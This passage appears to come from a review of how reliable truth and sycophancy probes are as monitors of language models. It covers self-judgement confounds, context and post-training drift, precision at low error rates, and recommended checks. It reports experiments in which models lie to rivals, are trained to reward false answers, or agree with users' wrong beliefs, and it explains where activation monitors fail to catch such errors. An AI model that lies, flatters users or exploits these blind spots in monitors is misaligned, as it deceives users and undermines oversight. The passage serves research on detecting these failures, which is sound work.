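The recovery is weaker evidence about knowledge than the perfect score suggests. The mixed training set was about twice as large, which may have helped the probe. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may read a retained copy of it. In a version where the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. That makes copying a less likely explanation, but this model lied to rivals in only about half of the trials, so the test doesn't replicate the main result.

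Most collections of correct and incorrect answers contain a similar ambiguity, because models usually judge their right answers to be right and often reject their wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from the model's own judgement. He sampled eight answers per question from four chat models, on mathematics and on film actors, and kept one right and one wrong answer where possible. He then asked the model to judge whether each was right, and compared the right answers it rejected with the wrong answers it endorsed.

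A difference-of-means direction trained on correctness in one subject ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in the other subject. This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. Lu's explanation resembles the one for reversed rankings on negated facts. Let $c$ be the part of the activation that goes with correctness and $j$ the part that goes with the model's judgement. A direction from rejected wrong answers to endorsed right ones contains both. On the conflict cases, the average score of endorsed wrong answers exceeds that of rejected right ones by

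$$4\big(\lVert j\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2\big)$$

The direction therefore follows the judgement whenever $j$ is longer than $c$. Lu selected questions on which the model gave both right and wrong answers and judged its answers confidently, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. They suggest that a probe may do well on average and still miss the model's confident errors, the errors a user is least likely to catch by asking the model.

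Surrounding text can also move the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared activations for the same statement with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four chat models, the truth directions with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had stored. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probe scores often shift even when the context should not affect whether the statement is true.

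Sometimes a probe still works in a new format but needs a different cut-off between true and false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain text separated true from false nearly as well in a chat format, but its scores were shifted. The paper therefore reports differences between scores rather than their absolute values. A monitor that raises an alarm below a fixed score can't avoid the problem this way, because it depends on the absolute values.

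### The same checkpoint

A probe trained before a model is updated and then kept frozen can lose accuracy afterward, even when a refitted probe recovers the signal. Post-training can also change which kinds of falsehood a truth probe detects. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The directions for sycophantic lies and for the other falsehoods were also less similar in the chat models.

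Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. The separation also depends partly on the method, since in two Qwen2.5 models it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, presents evidence that the two kinds of falsehood still share attention heads after post-training. In twelve models, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed when the model agreed with a user's wrong belief rather than a correct one, and again by how much it differed between false and true statements. The median overlap between the top heads was 67 per cent. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about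 70 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B differ only in post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39 per cent in the first to 3.5 per cent in the second, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

Both findings can be true because the same head can write different directions for different tasks. In Pandey's data, the shared heads wrote agreement with opinions in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. A monitor, however, depends on the direction rather than the head. Probes trained on sycophancy detected plain false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth, and Pandey considers none of them good enough for deployment.

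A probe that transfers to a new kind of case in one model may not transfer in another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes on cases where a model gives in to a user's factual error and tested them on cases where it gives in to a user's opinion. On the opinion cases, AUROC was 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, though both probes had scored above 0.9 on new factual cases.

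A model's behaviour is a poor guide to whether a probe needs refitting. When Pandey trained Mistral-7B against sycophancy, the sycophancy rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent, but the transfer of probes between sycophancy and false statements changed by less than 0.03 AUROC. Because a model's outputs can change greatly while the internal signal stays almost the same, a developer has to test the probe again after each update.

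### How often the model is wrong

Even a probe that works as well in use as in testing can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 5 per cent of them are wrong. A detector catches 80 per cent of the errors and flags 10 per cent of the correct answers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
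| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are real, or about 30 per cent. The detector is good by the field's standards. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93.

An alarm still raises the chance of an error from 5 to 30 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 1.2 per cent. That may be enough to decide which answers a person should check, but not to reject answers automatically. For at least half of the alarms to mark actual errors, the detector would have to flag no more than 4.2 per cent of correct answers while catching as many errors as it does now.

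The share of real alarms, called precision, depends on the share of wrong answers $\pi$, the hit rate $h$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector has very different precision at other error rates:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 7% |

Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of true and false statements, as in the top row. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues more generally that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can carry over to a new set of cases, but precision can't. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers.

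*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) therefore emphasises a precision-based measure for detecting the first token of a hallucinated passage. Such tokens made up 2.4 per cent of its main dataset. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all cut-offs, was 0.362. That is 15 times the 0.024 expected from guessing, but far below the score of a detector whose alarms are usually right.

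The problem affects detectors of every kind. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as citation checkers, without access to any model's activations. If 2 per cent of references are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

In practice the hit rate and false-alarm rate may get worse too. When Azizian and colleagues applied probes to a task that was missing from the training data, the probes accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average and only 52 per cent of correct ones. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a detector with those averages would flag 489 of every 1,000 answers, of which 33 would be wrong. Its precision would be 7 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent expected from picking answers at random. With a more cautious cut-off, the probes accepted only 9 per cent of wrong answers but also rejected 76 per cent of correct ones, which would lower precision to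 about 6 per cent.

### Checks to ask for

These failures suggest what a reader should look for before relying on a probe:

| Check | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings absent from the training data | The probe depends on particular phrasings | Phrasings and subjects that nobody tried |
| Negated statements | The probe detects only matching names or probable text | Properties that reverse along with truth, such as common belief |
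| Cases where truth and a rival target disagree | The probe follows that rival | Rivals that nobody separated |
| A refit after further training | The update removed the readable signal | Whether the new probe tracks the same property |
| A causal test | Changing the direction has no effect on the output | What the direction represents |
| A graded sample from actual use | The test set's error rate and detection rates were misleading | Rare errors and later changes in use |

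If a probe fails on new wording, retraining it on the reworded statements helps to show whether the problem is in the probe or the encoding. The probe also needs to be tested on negated statements at the layer where it will be used, because the same model can rank negated facts backwards at one layer and correctly at another.

Which conflict cases are most useful depends on the purpose. Those for catching a model's mistakes include wrong answers that the model endorses, which Lu's sampling method can supply with modest effort. To catch deception, developers also need cases where the prompt or the training rewards a false answer. They may not have labelled examples of these, especially for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. Jayabahu found a way to separate truth from the prescribed answer, but it requires such examples. Without them, a high score on honest conversations is weak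 evidence that the reading will work on dishonest ones.

A refitted probe needs the same conflict cases as the original. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a refitted probe and a frozen one both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe's AUROC for truth was 0.080 and the frozen probe's was 0.986. A drop after refitting may therefore occur because the new probe picked up another property, rather than because the model lost knowledge.

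Causal tests check whether changing a model's activations along a direction changes what the model does, which a probe's accuracy doesn't establish. Adding the direction from Jayabahu's perfectly accurate mixed probe to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. But when Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activation along a truth direction, the conclusion's position along that direction shifted, which suggests that the model uses such directions in inference. A monitor doesn't strictly need to pass a causal test, because information that the model ignores can still reveal an error. The test matters more when someone wants to correct the model by changing its activations, or claims that the model relies on the direction.

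Of these checks, only a graded sample measures how often an alarm is right in actual use. The sample has to include unflagged answers, because grading only the flagged ones gives the detector's precision but not the number of errors it misses. It also has to be fairly large. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain about 50 errors. If the detector catches 40 of them, its estimated hit rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 percentage points.
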